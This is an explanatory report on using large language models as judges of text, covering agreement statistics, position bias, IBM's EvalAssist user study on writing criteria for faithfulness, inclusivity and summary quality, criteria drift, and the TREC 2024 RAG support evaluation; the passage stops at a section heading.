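# Large language models as judges of faithfulness, inclusivity and summary quality

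## How a language model grades text, and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) prompted to grade or compare pieces of text, usually written by another language model. Developers use judges to choose between models, check a product's output and filter training data. They may want to know whether an answer stays true to its source, whether a summary is good, or whether an email leaves out some of the people it addresses. To find out how far to trust these verdicts, researchers have people grade the same texts and measure how often the model agrees with them. The many measures of agreement can give very different impressions of the same judge.

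### What a judge receives and returns

The prompt for a judge normally has four parts: the source material, such as an article or a set of documents; the text to grade; a criterion, which describes the quality being graded; and a scale or list of options. The criterion and its options together form a rubric. The judge returns one of the options, often with a short explanation. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool in which the model first writes an open-ended assessment, then picks an option with that assessment available to it.

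The main attractions of grading with a language model are cost and speed. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) put the cost of grading 1,600 news summaries at about $3.20, and estimated that human grading would cost 10 to 20 times as much. The 2025 DRAGUN track at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, evaluated research teams' systems for helping readers decide how far to trust a news article. The systems proposed questions to investigate and wrote short reports from documents they retrieved. The organisers, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, report in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) that they had the budget for human assessors to compare only 12,733 of 87,320 pairs of questions. Their judge, AutoJudge, which runs on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, processed 77,880 pairs and 780 reports in about 13 hours on one graphics card.

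### Faithfulness, summary quality and inclusivity

Take an invented notice and two summaries of it.

> Notice: The Mill Street library will close on 3 June so that builders can repair the roof. It will reopen on 1 September. Until then, members can return books at the town hall.
>
> Summary A: The Mill Street library will close on 3 June for roof repairs and reopen on 1 September.
>
> Summary B: The Mill Street library, the oldest in the county, will close on 3 June for roof repairs. Members can return books at the town hall.

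A text is faithful if it says only what its source supports. Summary A is faithful. Summary B is not, even if the library is the oldest in the county, because the notice does not mention the library's age. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) draws the usual distinction between factuality, which is consistency with world knowledge, and faithfulness, which is alignment with a specific source. A summary can also be faithful but false, for example if it repeats a closing date that the notice misprints.

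Statements that the source contradicts or does not support are called hallucinations. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides them into intrinsic hallucinations, which garble information from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information from outside it. In one of the paper's examples, a model's summary of a BBC article about the London mayoral election added the year, "2016", which the article never mentions. The year was correct, but it was still an extrinsic hallucination. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the paper's sample were wrong. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions that improve a summary, but they noted that the field had no consensus on this. A rubric therefore has to specify whether true additions are acceptable. Otherwise one grader will fail Summary B for the clause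 about the county, while another will check the clause, find it true and pass the summary.

Summary quality is a broader notion. Many studies take their definition from *SummEval* (2020), a collection of graded news summaries, which splits quality into four dimensions:

- Relevance: the summary contains the important points of the article and only those.
- Consistency: its facts match the facts in the article. This is close to faithfulness under another name.
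- Fluency: each sentence is well written and grammatical.
- Coherence: the sentences fit together as a whole.

Summary A is better on consistency. B is arguably better on relevance, since a library member probably wants to know where to return books. When a rubric has only a single overall grade, the judge has to weigh the dimensions itself, and human graders may weigh them differently.

Inclusivity is the hardest of the three to define. Roughly, an inclusive text avoids excluding or demeaning its readers. *Gender Bias in Text* (2022) lists exclusionary terms, which use a gendered word for a person of unknown gender, such as "policeman" for any police officer or "his" for a programmer's laptop. *An Evaluation of LLMs for Detecting Harmful Computing Terms* (2025) compared how well several models pick out non-inclusive computing terms when given the same prompt. But an email can avoid every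 listed term and still assume that all its readers can climb the stairs to the meeting room. People also disagree about what counts as inclusive, so two colleagues may write different criteria for the same judge.

### Direct assessment and pairwise comparison

A judge can grade the library summaries in two ways. In direct assessment, it labels or scores one summary at a time. If asked "Does the summary state only what the notice supports?", with the options "yes" and "no", a good judge answers "yes" for A and "no" for B. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of the two summaries. If asked which is more faithful, it should pick A.

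Pairwise comparison takes more judgments than direct assessment. Ten texts need ten direct assessments but 45 comparisons to cover every pair, and a hundred texts need 4,950 comparisons. Comparison also gives no absolute standard, since the better of two texts may still be bad. But it can reveal small differences that a five-point scale would hide.

Comparison also has a characteristic fault, position bias, in which the verdict changes when the options appear in another order. For example, a judge might pick summary A when A comes first, but pick B when B comes first. It has chosen the first slot both times, so its verdicts are no evidence of which summary is better. The test is to run each comparison in both orders and count how often the verdict changes.

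In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models write fixed-length summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, then had four judges choose between them. Swapping the order of the two summaries flipped the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, where choosing at random would flip it on half. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could turn a preference for the first summary into a preference for the second. These were hard cases, since the summaries were near-paraphrases and the judges could not declare a tie. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a median flip rate of only 9% among 16 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers with human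 preferences.

Repeating the same prompt will not expose position bias, because the model can repeat the bias each time. Norman and colleagues ran the small model Qwen 3 8B several times on the same pairs and got almost perfectly stable verdicts (a reliability of 0.992 out of 1). But when each pair was shown in both orders, the text in one of the two positions won about 69% of the time.

Direct assessment can show some position bias even though the judge sees only one text, because the judge still chooses from a list of scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated a five-point rubric so that every score appeared equally often in every position on the list. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time.

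### Agreement on single texts

Suppose human graders and a model judge label the same 100 answers as faithful or unfaithful. Each side labels 90 as faithful, but not the same 90.

| | Judge: faithful | Judge: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders: faithful | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Human graders: unfaithful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The simplest measure is percent agreement:

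percent agreement = matching verdicts ÷ all verdicts = (84 + 4) ÷ 100 = 88%

That sounds respectable until one considers a judge that answers "faithful" every time without reading anything. It would score 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It first works out how often two graders would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Here both say "faithful" 90% of the time, so chance alone would have them agree on "faithful" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and on "unfaithful" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% together. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the graders actually fill:

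kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that labels everything "faithful" scores 0. By a widely used convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

Balanced accuracy takes the human labels as correct and gives both classes equal weight, however rare one of them is:

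balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faithful answers judged correctly + share of unfaithful answers judged correctly) = ½ × (84/90 + 4/10) = 67%

Guessing gives 50%. The second term in the bracket is the share of unfaithful answers that the judge finds, here four out of ten, so it matters most when the purpose is to catch errors.

DRAGUN shows the same effect in real data. Human assessors and AutoJudge each checked every report against a list of facts that a careful reader would want, and marked whether the report supported, partly supported or contradicted each fact, or didn't mention it ("none"). Raw agreement was 86.7%, but kappa was only 0.50 because 86.4% of the human labels were "none". A program that always answered "none" would have agreed with the assessors about as often as AutoJudge did.

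Critics rightly object that kappa falls when one label dominates. The DRAGUN organisers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and avoids this problem; it came to 0.85. But AC1 errs on the high side. In the invented example it is also 0.85, and the judge that labels everything "faithful" would get 0.89.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to kappa for other reasons. They argue that if the human labels are trustworthy, a judge should be assessed by how often it gets each class right, and correcting for chance is irrelevant. They add that kappa changes with how rare a class is. For example, if the invented judge grades 1,000 answers of which only ten are unfaithful, and makes mistakes at the same rates as before, its balanced accuracy stays at 67%, while kappa falls from 0.33 to 0.08.

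The judge a developer adopts can depend on the measure used. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated policy. The first judge found 63 of the violations and the second found 47, but the second raised far fewer false alarms. The second judge therefore scores higher on plain accuracy (90% to 85%), while the first scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

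It also helps to check that two figures describe the same items. Norman and colleagues report that the best of their 21 judges on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched human preferences 85% of the time with a kappa of 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third. But with that much chance agreement, 85% would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the gap probably arises because their percentage leaves out the pairs that human graders called a tie.

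### Scores, ranks and whole systems

When graders give scores instead of yes-or-no labels, a near miss should count for less than a wild one, and other measures come in.

- Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among graders with the disagreement that chance would produce. It works for any number of graders, tolerates missing ratings and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.
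- The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts, as opposed to differences between graders and random error.
- Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line.
- Spearman's correlation does the same for ranks, so only the order of the texts counts.
- Kendall's correlation, or tau, goes through every pair of items and takes the share that both graders put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

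All three correlations ignore a constant offset. A judge that scores every text one point lower than human graders do can correlate perfectly with them without ever giving the same score. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports the average size of the judge's error and a separate kappa for agreement on pass or fail.

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the measures can diverge. It compared judges with human raters on material from Bloomberg's legal research service. GPT-4o gave the same rating as the humans 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.35, an alpha of 0.70 and a Spearman correlation of 0.73. The older LLaMA2-70B gave the same rating only 26% of the time, with a kappa of 0.07, which is barely above chance. Its Spearman correlation was still 0.68, so its rankings were reasonably close to the humans' even though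 its grades usually differed from theirs.

Rankings matter because many people use a judge to find out which system is best, and care little about any one text. Item-level agreement is agreement on single texts, and system-level agreement is agreement on the order of the systems that wrote them. Suppose three systems write 100 answers each, and the judge fails one in ten faithful answers and passes half of the unfaithful ones.

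| System | Faithful according to human graders | Faithful according to the judge | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 86 | 14 |
| B | 80 | 82 | 18 |
| C | 70 | 78 | 22 |

The judge gets 54 of 300 answers wrong, and its kappa is 0.42. It still ranks the systems correctly, so Kendall's tau is 1, but it shrinks gaps of ten points between them to four. Collot and colleagues give the general rule that the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the share of faithful answers the judge passes and the share of unfaithful answers it passes, here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Small differences between systems will therefore be hidden by noise unless the judge grades a great many texts.

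The rule assumes that the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for every system. If the judge missed all 30 of C's unfaithful answers, C would score 93 and come first. One possible cause of such misses is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a similar model wrote.

In DRAGUN, AutoJudge's kappa of 0.50 on the reports went with a tau of 0.872 across 26 submitted runs, so it ordered roughly 94% of the pairs of runs as the assessors did. On the track's other task, matching questions, kappa was nearly the same at 0.47, but tau was only 0.678. Agreement on single items is therefore not enough to establish how well a judge ranks runs. Even when the ranking is good, that does not justify acting on a single verdict, for instance by blocking an answer that the judge calls unfaithful.

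### Why agreement among people is the yardstick

A kappa of 0.5 might be excellent or poor, depending on how well people agree with each other on the same task. If two careful readers reach only 0.5 on whether an email is inclusive, a judge that reaches 0.5 with each of them is doing about as well as a third reader would. If the readers reach 0.8 with each other, a judge at 0.5 is clearly worse than a person. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes it as standard practice to consider a judge reliable if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

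In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers checked 200 verdicts and agreed with each other on 94.5% of them (kappa 0.82). The judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64). This agreement is decent but lower than that between the reviewers, so the judge cannot yet replace a second reviewer. When it erred, it was usually too lenient.

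Some model judges agree with human experts at least as well as the experts agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) had three experts grade 1,994 answers against reference answers. The average kappa between two experts was 0.80. They then tested 54 models, and a few had slightly higher agreement with the experts, including Mixtral 8x22B at 0.81.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If two people each mislabel one text in ten, at random and independently, they will agree 82% of the time, while a flawless judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time. Agreement between people is therefore a useful comparison for a model's score but not a strict upper limit. Han and colleagues are still cautious about the high-scoring models, since extra consistency could also mean that a model oversimplifies difficult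 cases.

Human graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Under the usual definition of faithfulness, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that human graders often pass a summary when most of it is supported. They had five models check summaries from four benchmarks sentence by sentence. On one benchmark, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that human graders had labelled faithful. On the other three, the figure was between 2% and 14%. A human reviewer then checked a small sample of 78 flagged sentences and confirmed 61 as unfaithful. On labels like these, a judge that correctly applies the strict definition gets a lower agreement score each time it catches an error that the human graders let pass.

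## The EvalAssist study: fifteen practitioners judging answers, emails and summaries

Most comparisons of LLM judges with people use criteria that researchers fixed in advance, but Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM asked users to write their own. They gave 15 practitioners a judge, some texts and a quality to look for, then recorded how each person wrote, tested and rewrote a criterion until satisfied with it. Because the same people used the same tool for faithfulness, inclusivity and summary quality, the study allows a comparison of all three. It is much better evidence about how people write criteria than about how accurate the judges were.

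### How EvalAssist reaches a verdict

A user first chooses direct assessment or pairwise comparison, then enters the context (such as a policy document or news article) and the texts to grade. The user also writes a criterion and, for direct assessment, as many answer options as they like. Users can enter the result they expect to see whether the judge agrees.

The judge then works in four steps:

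1. It reads the context, the text and the criterion, and writes a brief assessment. The prompt tells it to keep to the criterion and avoid general comments on quality.
2. A second prompt has the model condense this assessment. The user sees the shorter version as the judge's explanation.
3. The tool shows the model the options again and works out which one the model considers the most probable continuation. That option becomes the verdict.
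4. The tool repeats the process with the options in a different order. If the verdict changes, it warns the user of position bias.

The third step uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After a favourable assessment, the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "No" 0.20, and EvalAssist would return "Yes". A model that writes its answer freely may reply "Mostly yes", which is not one of the allowed answers. Ashktorab and colleagues found the probability method slower but much more reliable. However, the verdict alone doesn't show how close the decision was, since probabilities of 0.46 for "Yes" and 0.44 for "No" produce the same result as 0.90 and 0.02.

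The order of the steps also affects how useful the explanation is. Because the prompt instructs the model to check its answer against its assessment, the explanation and verdict will usually agree, even when both are wrong. If the model misreads the policy document in its assessment, it will probably repeat the mistake in its verdict and give the user a coherent argument for it.

In pairwise comparison, the tool compares each text with every other and ranks the texts by the share of comparisons they win. Four texts need six comparisons, and a consistent judge will give them win rates of 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. Each comparison has its own explanation, so the user has six explanations to read.

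Ashktorab and colleagues list prompts for four judge models: Mixtral 8x7B, from December 2023; the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, from April 2024; and Prometheus 2 8x7B, from May 2024, which its developers trained to grade text. Only the Prometheus prompt calls for the feedback and the score in a single reply. All four models are now more than two and a half years old, so the study's figures, especially those on position bias, may not hold for newer judges.

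### Three tasks, each done twice

The participants all worked at IBM and had experience evaluating models. They ranged from research interns to a "Distinguished Engineer and Master Inventor". The team recruited them through the company's Slack channels and from existing EvalAssist users, so they may have been more favourable to the tool than outsiders would be. Each person did three tasks under both strategies, in an order that varied between participants, and answered a short survey after each one.

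- **Faithfulness.** The texts were answers from a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a model answers from them. In one set, someone asks about using a corporate credit card to upgrade a business trip to business class. The sample answer advises paying the business-class portion with a personal card. Participants had to write a criterion for whether an answer was faithful to the reference document.
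- **Inclusivity.** The texts were emails about an office Christmas party, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22B. Participants had to write a criterion for how inclusive they were.
- **Preference.** The texts were news summaries from the SummEval collection. The example concerns the auction of a dress that Vivien Leigh wore in *Gone with the Wind*. Participants decided for themselves what made one summary preferable to another.

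### More runs, better explanations, no clear difference in agreement

The clearest result was that practitioners ran the judge more often under direct assessment than under pairwise comparison, by an average of 0.72 evaluations per task (F(1,14) = 12.64, p = 0.003). If the assessment strategy made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

Participants ran few evaluations. Fifteen people did six tasks each, for a total of 90 sessions, and the paper counts 131 evaluations, or just under 1.5 per session. Given the gap of 0.72 between the two methods, people ran about 1.8 evaluations per session under direct assessment and 1.1 under pairwise comparison. In most pairwise sessions, they probably ran the judge only once.

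Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that direct assessment engaged people more because it made them feel more in control. That fits the comments they collected, but other explanations are possible. A rubric gives users more to adjust, because they can change the options as well as the criterion. People may also have needed more attempts because their first rubrics worked badly. The number of runs can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't measure the quality of the final criterion.

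Participants also found explanations more helpful in direct assessment than in pairwise comparison, by 0.73 points on a five-point scale (F(1,14) = 7.79, p = 0.014). The tool's layout probably accounts for part of this difference, because in pairwise comparison the explanations appeared only in a pop-up window after a click, and several participants did not notice them. The result is also weaker than the result for the number of runs, and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the half-dozen outcomes the team tested.

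Trust in the judge did not differ significantly between strategies or tasks. Mental effort did not differ significantly between strategies either, but participants found summarization harder than question answering, by 0.78 points (p = 0.001). This may be partly because the summary task came with no definition of quality. One participant preferred pairwise comparison for summaries because their "goodness" is "very abstract and can be broad".

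Position bias appeared in 35% of evaluations. A preprint of the study applies this percentage to 196 evaluations but elsewhere gives the total as 131, without explaining the difference. The 35% is also not comparable with the flip rates that Zarei and colleagues and Norman and colleagues measured for single pairs. If the tool raised its warning whenever any of the six comparisons among four texts flipped, and flips were independent, a flip rate of only 7% per pair would trigger the warning in 35% of evaluations.

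People found the warning useful, and some responded by simplifying or rephrasing their criteria. That can help if a vague criterion has left two options nearly equal. But the problem may also be the judge, in which case it is better to change the model or treat the flipped pair as a tie.

Seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison, and four said their preference depended on the task. Those who preferred direct assessment mentioned clarity and control. One pointed out that a ranking still produces a winner when all the texts are bad. Those who preferred pairwise comparison found it easier to write one sentence than a full rubric. One participant whose preference depended on the task would use direct assessment for classification or compliance, and pairwise comparison for finding the single best text.

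### Criteria that fit only one text

Participants changed their criteria by adding and removing options, inserting if-then rules, giving examples of good and bad texts, and listing things the judge should rule out. The most common change was to make the criterion more specific. In their conference slides, Ashktorab and colleagues report that this made up 37% of changes and warn that it led to overly narrow criteria.

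The clearest example comes from the summary task, where one participant's criterion was that the summary should describe the dress worn by Vivien Leigh and give the price and date. This may be a good test for summaries of that article, but summaries of any other article will fail it. A more general version might be "the summary names the main subject of the article and the most important figures and dates". A user who sees only one article can't discover that the narrow version is a problem, because the judge's verdicts look right.

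This undermines the tool's main purpose, which is to let people refine a criterion on a few texts and then apply it to thousands. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing users varied articles and outputs while they are still writing their criteria.

Other participants wrote very general criteria, such as "Which is the best summary?" or "The email is inclusive." These apply to any text, but they don't define "best" or "inclusive" for the judge. A few people using pairwise comparison also instructed the judge to consider each summary independently of the others, which defeats the purpose of comparing them.

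Participants asked different questions even about faithfulness, which had a definition. One asked whether the answer contained hallucinations, another whether it answered the customer correctly according to the document, and a third whether the employee had claimed only the fare that company policy allows. Suppose the chatbot gives the right advice about the credit card but adds that upgrades usually cost $900, a figure that isn't in the document. The answer fails the hallucination test, could pass the correctness test, and may well pass the fare test.

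### One party invitation, four meanings of "inclusive"

The problem is worst in the email task. The paper's sample email, with the subject line "Join Us for a Multicultural Holiday Celebration!", proposes decorating the office with Christmas trees, Hanukkah menorahs, Kwanzaa kinaras and Diwali lamps, and promises music and food from several traditions. It invites staff to wear clothing that reflects their heritage and to bring either a wrapped gift costing under $20 or a small item that represents their culture.

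Participants wrote criteria with four quite different meanings. Applied to this email, they give the following results.

| What the criterion requires | What the email contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It mentions different cultures and holidays, and uses words such as "holiday" and "festive" | Four named holidays, and both words | Pass |
| It is very formal and contains no words tied to a gender, race, ethnicity or culture | Four named holidays and several cultural customs | Fail |
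| It favours no religion, does not assume that everyone celebrates a particular holiday, and avoids denominational words | Similar treatment of several traditions, but many denominational words | Mixed |
| The gift price is within a $40 budget | Gifts under $20 | Pass |

The judge reaches opposite verdicts under the first two criteria, and neither is a mistake. An invented email, "You are invited to the staff party in the main hall on 20 December at 6 p.m.", fails the first criterion because it names no cultures or holidays, but passes the second because it is formal and neutral. The two criteria therefore rank the two emails in opposite orders.

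The third criterion is hard to apply even on its own. Its author wanted an email that favoured no religion and used no denominational words. The multicultural email arguably meets the first demand by naming many traditions, but naming them breaks the second. The criterion doesn't specify which demand takes priority, so the judge has to choose.

Ashktorab and colleagues classify the fourth criterion as financial inclusivity. A junior employee might care about it more than about the cultural criteria, because an email could satisfy all of those and still embarrass people who cannot afford the gift.

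A more capable judge would not resolve this disagreement. The better a model follows instructions, the more reliably it will pass the sample email for one participant and fail it for another. A vague criterion makes the disagreement harder to see, because the judge applies one of the meanings and the user may not notice which. After a pairwise email session, one participant complained that the model was "opinionated" and "didn't enforce my criteria".

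Someone therefore has to define "inclusive" before measuring whether a judge can detect it. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend involving all stakeholders in writing the criterion, but in their study the practitioners wrote it alone. The practitioners were not there to speak for readers the email might leave out, and ratings from those readers are a separate kind of evidence.

### How much the agreement figures can show

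At the end of each task, participants indicated whether they agreed with the judge's verdicts. Agreement differed between the tasks, but not significantly (F(2,28) = 2.73, p = 0.08). The largest gap was between question answering and email, which the paper gives as −0.633 (p = 0.08) without naming the task with the higher agreement. If the subtraction follows the order in which the paper names the tasks, agreement was higher on the emails. That would be odd if agreement reflected how well defined a quality is, but it would make sense if participants mostly checked whether the judge had followed their instructions. With 15 participants, the gap may also be noise.

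Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that agreement was stronger under direct assessment, but their results do not support this. They included both task and strategy in their analysis of agreement, and reported no effect of strategy, only a marginal effect of task. People ran more evaluations under direct assessment and preferred it, but neither finding shows that agreement was stronger.

There is a deeper difficulty with the measure. Consider an invented user who has four emails and expects the verdicts yes, no, yes, no. The judge returns yes, yes, yes, no, so they agree on three out of four. The user can now reach full agreement in three ways:

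- rewrite the criterion until the judge rejects the second email;
- switch to another judge model that already rejects it;
- read the judge's explanation, find it convincing and change the expected answer to yes.

Participants did all three. One kept the same criterion throughout a question-answering task while changing the judge model and the options. Others changed their expected results partway through, often because an explanation had persuaded them. In the invented case, the final figure is 100% on every route, but the third route improves neither the judge nor the criterion.

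Participants who changed their minds may have been right to do so. One in the question-answering task wrote that the judge was "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric" and had exposed gaps in a quick assessment. People do overlook unsupported statements, as Zhang and colleagues found when they checked summaries that human graders had passed. But a fluent explanation can also lead someone to abandon a correct answer, and the study has no independent labels to distinguish these cases. In a useful follow-up, other people would grade the same texts without seeing the judge's output, and researchers would count how many of the changed answers had moved closer to those grades.

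Participants also reported their final agreement on the same texts they had used to refine the criterion, so a criterion that fit only those texts, such as one about Vivien Leigh's dress, could score perfectly. To find out whether a criterion works, the user needs to test it, unchanged, on new texts.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a stricter check. In its worked example, a student uses a judge to compare two versions of a prompt for an AI system that writes feedback. One version asks for plain writing and so produces shorter text, but the judge tends to reward length: its scores have a correlation of 0.43 with the length of the response. The student draws a random sample of 15 outputs from each version and grades them by hand without knowing which version each came from. A method called prediction-powered inference then uses these grades to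 correct the judge's scores. In its simplest form, for each version:

corrected average = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) over the hand-graded sample

If the judge gives the plain version an average of 18 points out of 25, and the student's grades on the sample average 1.5 points higher than the judge's, the corrected average is 19.5. This works even if the judge is biased, because the sample shows how large its error is.

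The correction requires human grades that the judge has not influenced. If the student had read the judge's explanations and changed every grade to match the judge's, the second term would be zero and the bias would stay in the result. EvalAssist's explanations help people write better criteria, but once people have read them, their agreement with the judge is weak evidence that the judge is right.

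### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "criteria drift" for the habit of revising a criterion while grading. People need criteria to grade texts, but they find out what their criteria are by grading.

Shankar and colleagues observed nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, either as code or as prompts for a judge. Meanwhile, the user gives sample outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool keeps the checks that best match these grades. The practitioners used EvalGen to check a model's lists of the entities (such as people or companies) mentioned in tweets.

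The practitioners' criteria drifted in two ways. Some participants added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and some reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants required every extracted entity to be a proper noun and at first failed any output that broke the rule. After seeing how often the outputs broke it, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Five of the nine participants showed both kinds of drift, and the other four showed neither.

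Drift makes it harder to test a judge against the grades. If a person grades ten outputs under the "all proper nouns" rule and ten more under the "most" rule, a judge that applies the final rule perfectly will still disagree with some of the first ten grades. Some EvalGen users corrected their earlier grades. Another twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that it was bad.

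People can also discover that they meant different things by the same criterion. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags in the list of entities. One wanted the tool to ignore any entity that appeared as a hashtag, so that "#Nike" would produce nothing. Another wanted "Nike" listed without the symbol. Both received the same check for the hashtag character, which matched only one participant's grades. This resembles the disagreement over the party email on a smaller scale, although the task seems purely technical.

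Shankar and colleagues think people's criteria would not settle even with more time, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep raising new questions about what a rule means. Their evidence comes from single sessions with nine people, so it shows that criteria change early on but not whether they ever stop changing. A team can still choose a point at which to stop changing a criterion and regrade the earlier texts under it.

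*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a team building a chatbot, records a similar process among experts in teaching. Their criteria became more descriptive as they reviewed the rubric, and they found disagreements between their own assessments and the judge's. But they made only minor edits because they could not change a criterion and immediately see new scores. The team instead tried different judge prompts until the results came closer to the manual assessments. EvalAssist shows users the effect of a change at once, which makes it easier to revise criteria thoroughly but also easier to fit them too closely to a few examples.

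Criteria drift and persuasion by the judge both happened in the IBM study, but they are different. A person grading without a model can learn from the texts that a criterion needs changing. When the judge's explanation prompts the change, the person's answers are no longer independent of the system they are supposed to test.

### Later work on EvalAssist

IBM has continued to develop the tool. Ashktorab and colleagues reported in July 2025 that several hundred people at the company were using it, and that it now included models trained specifically to detect harmful or risky outputs. It is also available as open-source software.

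The main later addition is a feature that uses a model to write new texts on which the user can test a criterion. Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* to address the shortage of varied test cases. The user chooses a subject area, a length, a persona, such as an angry customer, and how many texts should fall under each option of the rubric. The user can also request borderline cases between the options.

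In one of their illustrations, an engineer writes a criterion for toxic replies from a customer-support chatbot. Using the test cases, the engineer finds that the judge also flags replies that repeat a customer's angry words to show sympathy, and rewrites the criterion to allow them. The engineer might have missed this problem by testing only a few typical examples.

Before building the feature, the team interviewed five practitioners, who worried that testing could become circular, with a model checked against text that models wrote. One called synthetic data a "copy of a copy" that could amplify bias at each step, and questioned whether it could capture terms as subjective as "inclusive".

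The feature's design gives some support to that last doubt. EvalAssist derives its definition of a borderline case from the criterion and options the user has already written, and it keeps this definition hidden. A user who thinks inclusivity means naming many holidays will probably receive emails that name two or three, which would help the user decide how many are enough. The user is less likely to receive an email that names no holiday but is still welcoming, or one that sets an expensive gift budget, either of which might lead the user to question the criterion itself.

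In a larger follow-up study, 24 practitioners each tried the tool with and without the test-case generator, reports Hyo Jin Do, a user researcher on the team. Without it, they could write their own test cases or take them from ten real examples. With it, they produced significantly more test cases, which were also longer and more varied, at no extra mental effort, and most of them preferred it. But the generated cases affected participants' criteria, and how closely the judge's verdicts matched their expectations, about as much as real or hand-written examples did. The generator therefore saves work, particularly where privacy rules keep real data out of reach.

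## Support for cited answers at TREC 2024: a model against trained assessors

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, with trained assessors on 10,907 sentence-passage pairs. For 6,742 of these, the assessors did not see the judge's label, unlike the practitioners in the IBM study, who saw their judge's verdicts. On those pairs, GPT-4o matched the assessor only 56% of the time, but it ranked the competing systems in nearly the same order as the assessors did. Another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements and sided with the model more often than with the assessors.

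### One sentence and one passage at a time

The labels come from the 2024 RAG track at TREC, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Research teams received questions from Bing's search logs, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships". Their systems had to write an answer from a collection of 113.5 million web passages and cite the passages behind each sentence. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o then graded 45 runs on 36 questions for support, which is the faithfulness of one answer sentence to one passage it cites. They chose between three labels:

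- **Full support:** the passage supports everything in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the passage supports some of the sentence but not all of it.
- **No support:** the passage supports none of it.

GPT-4o received one sentence and one passage at a time and returned a label without an explanation. Its prompt included a warning that fluent answers can contain slight inaccuracies, and a suggestion to check whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of the sentence.

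On 22 questions, the assessors labelled 6,742 pairs from scratch. On the other 14, they also saw GPT-4o's label for each of the 4,165 pairs and could keep or change it, which Thakur and colleagues call "post-editing".

A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the budget did not cover reading them all, so the assessors and GPT-4o checked only the first. The support grade therefore covers less than a user might expect. For example, one sentence in the Taylor Swift answer says that the age gap between Swift and the singer John Mayer, together with Mayer's reputation, strained their relationship and left Swift feeling taken advantage of. It cites three passages, and the first confirms only the age gap and the reputation, so the assessor and GPT-4o both graded it "partial support". The other two passages may well have supported the rest, but nobody graded them for this sentence.

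### From labels to a score for each system

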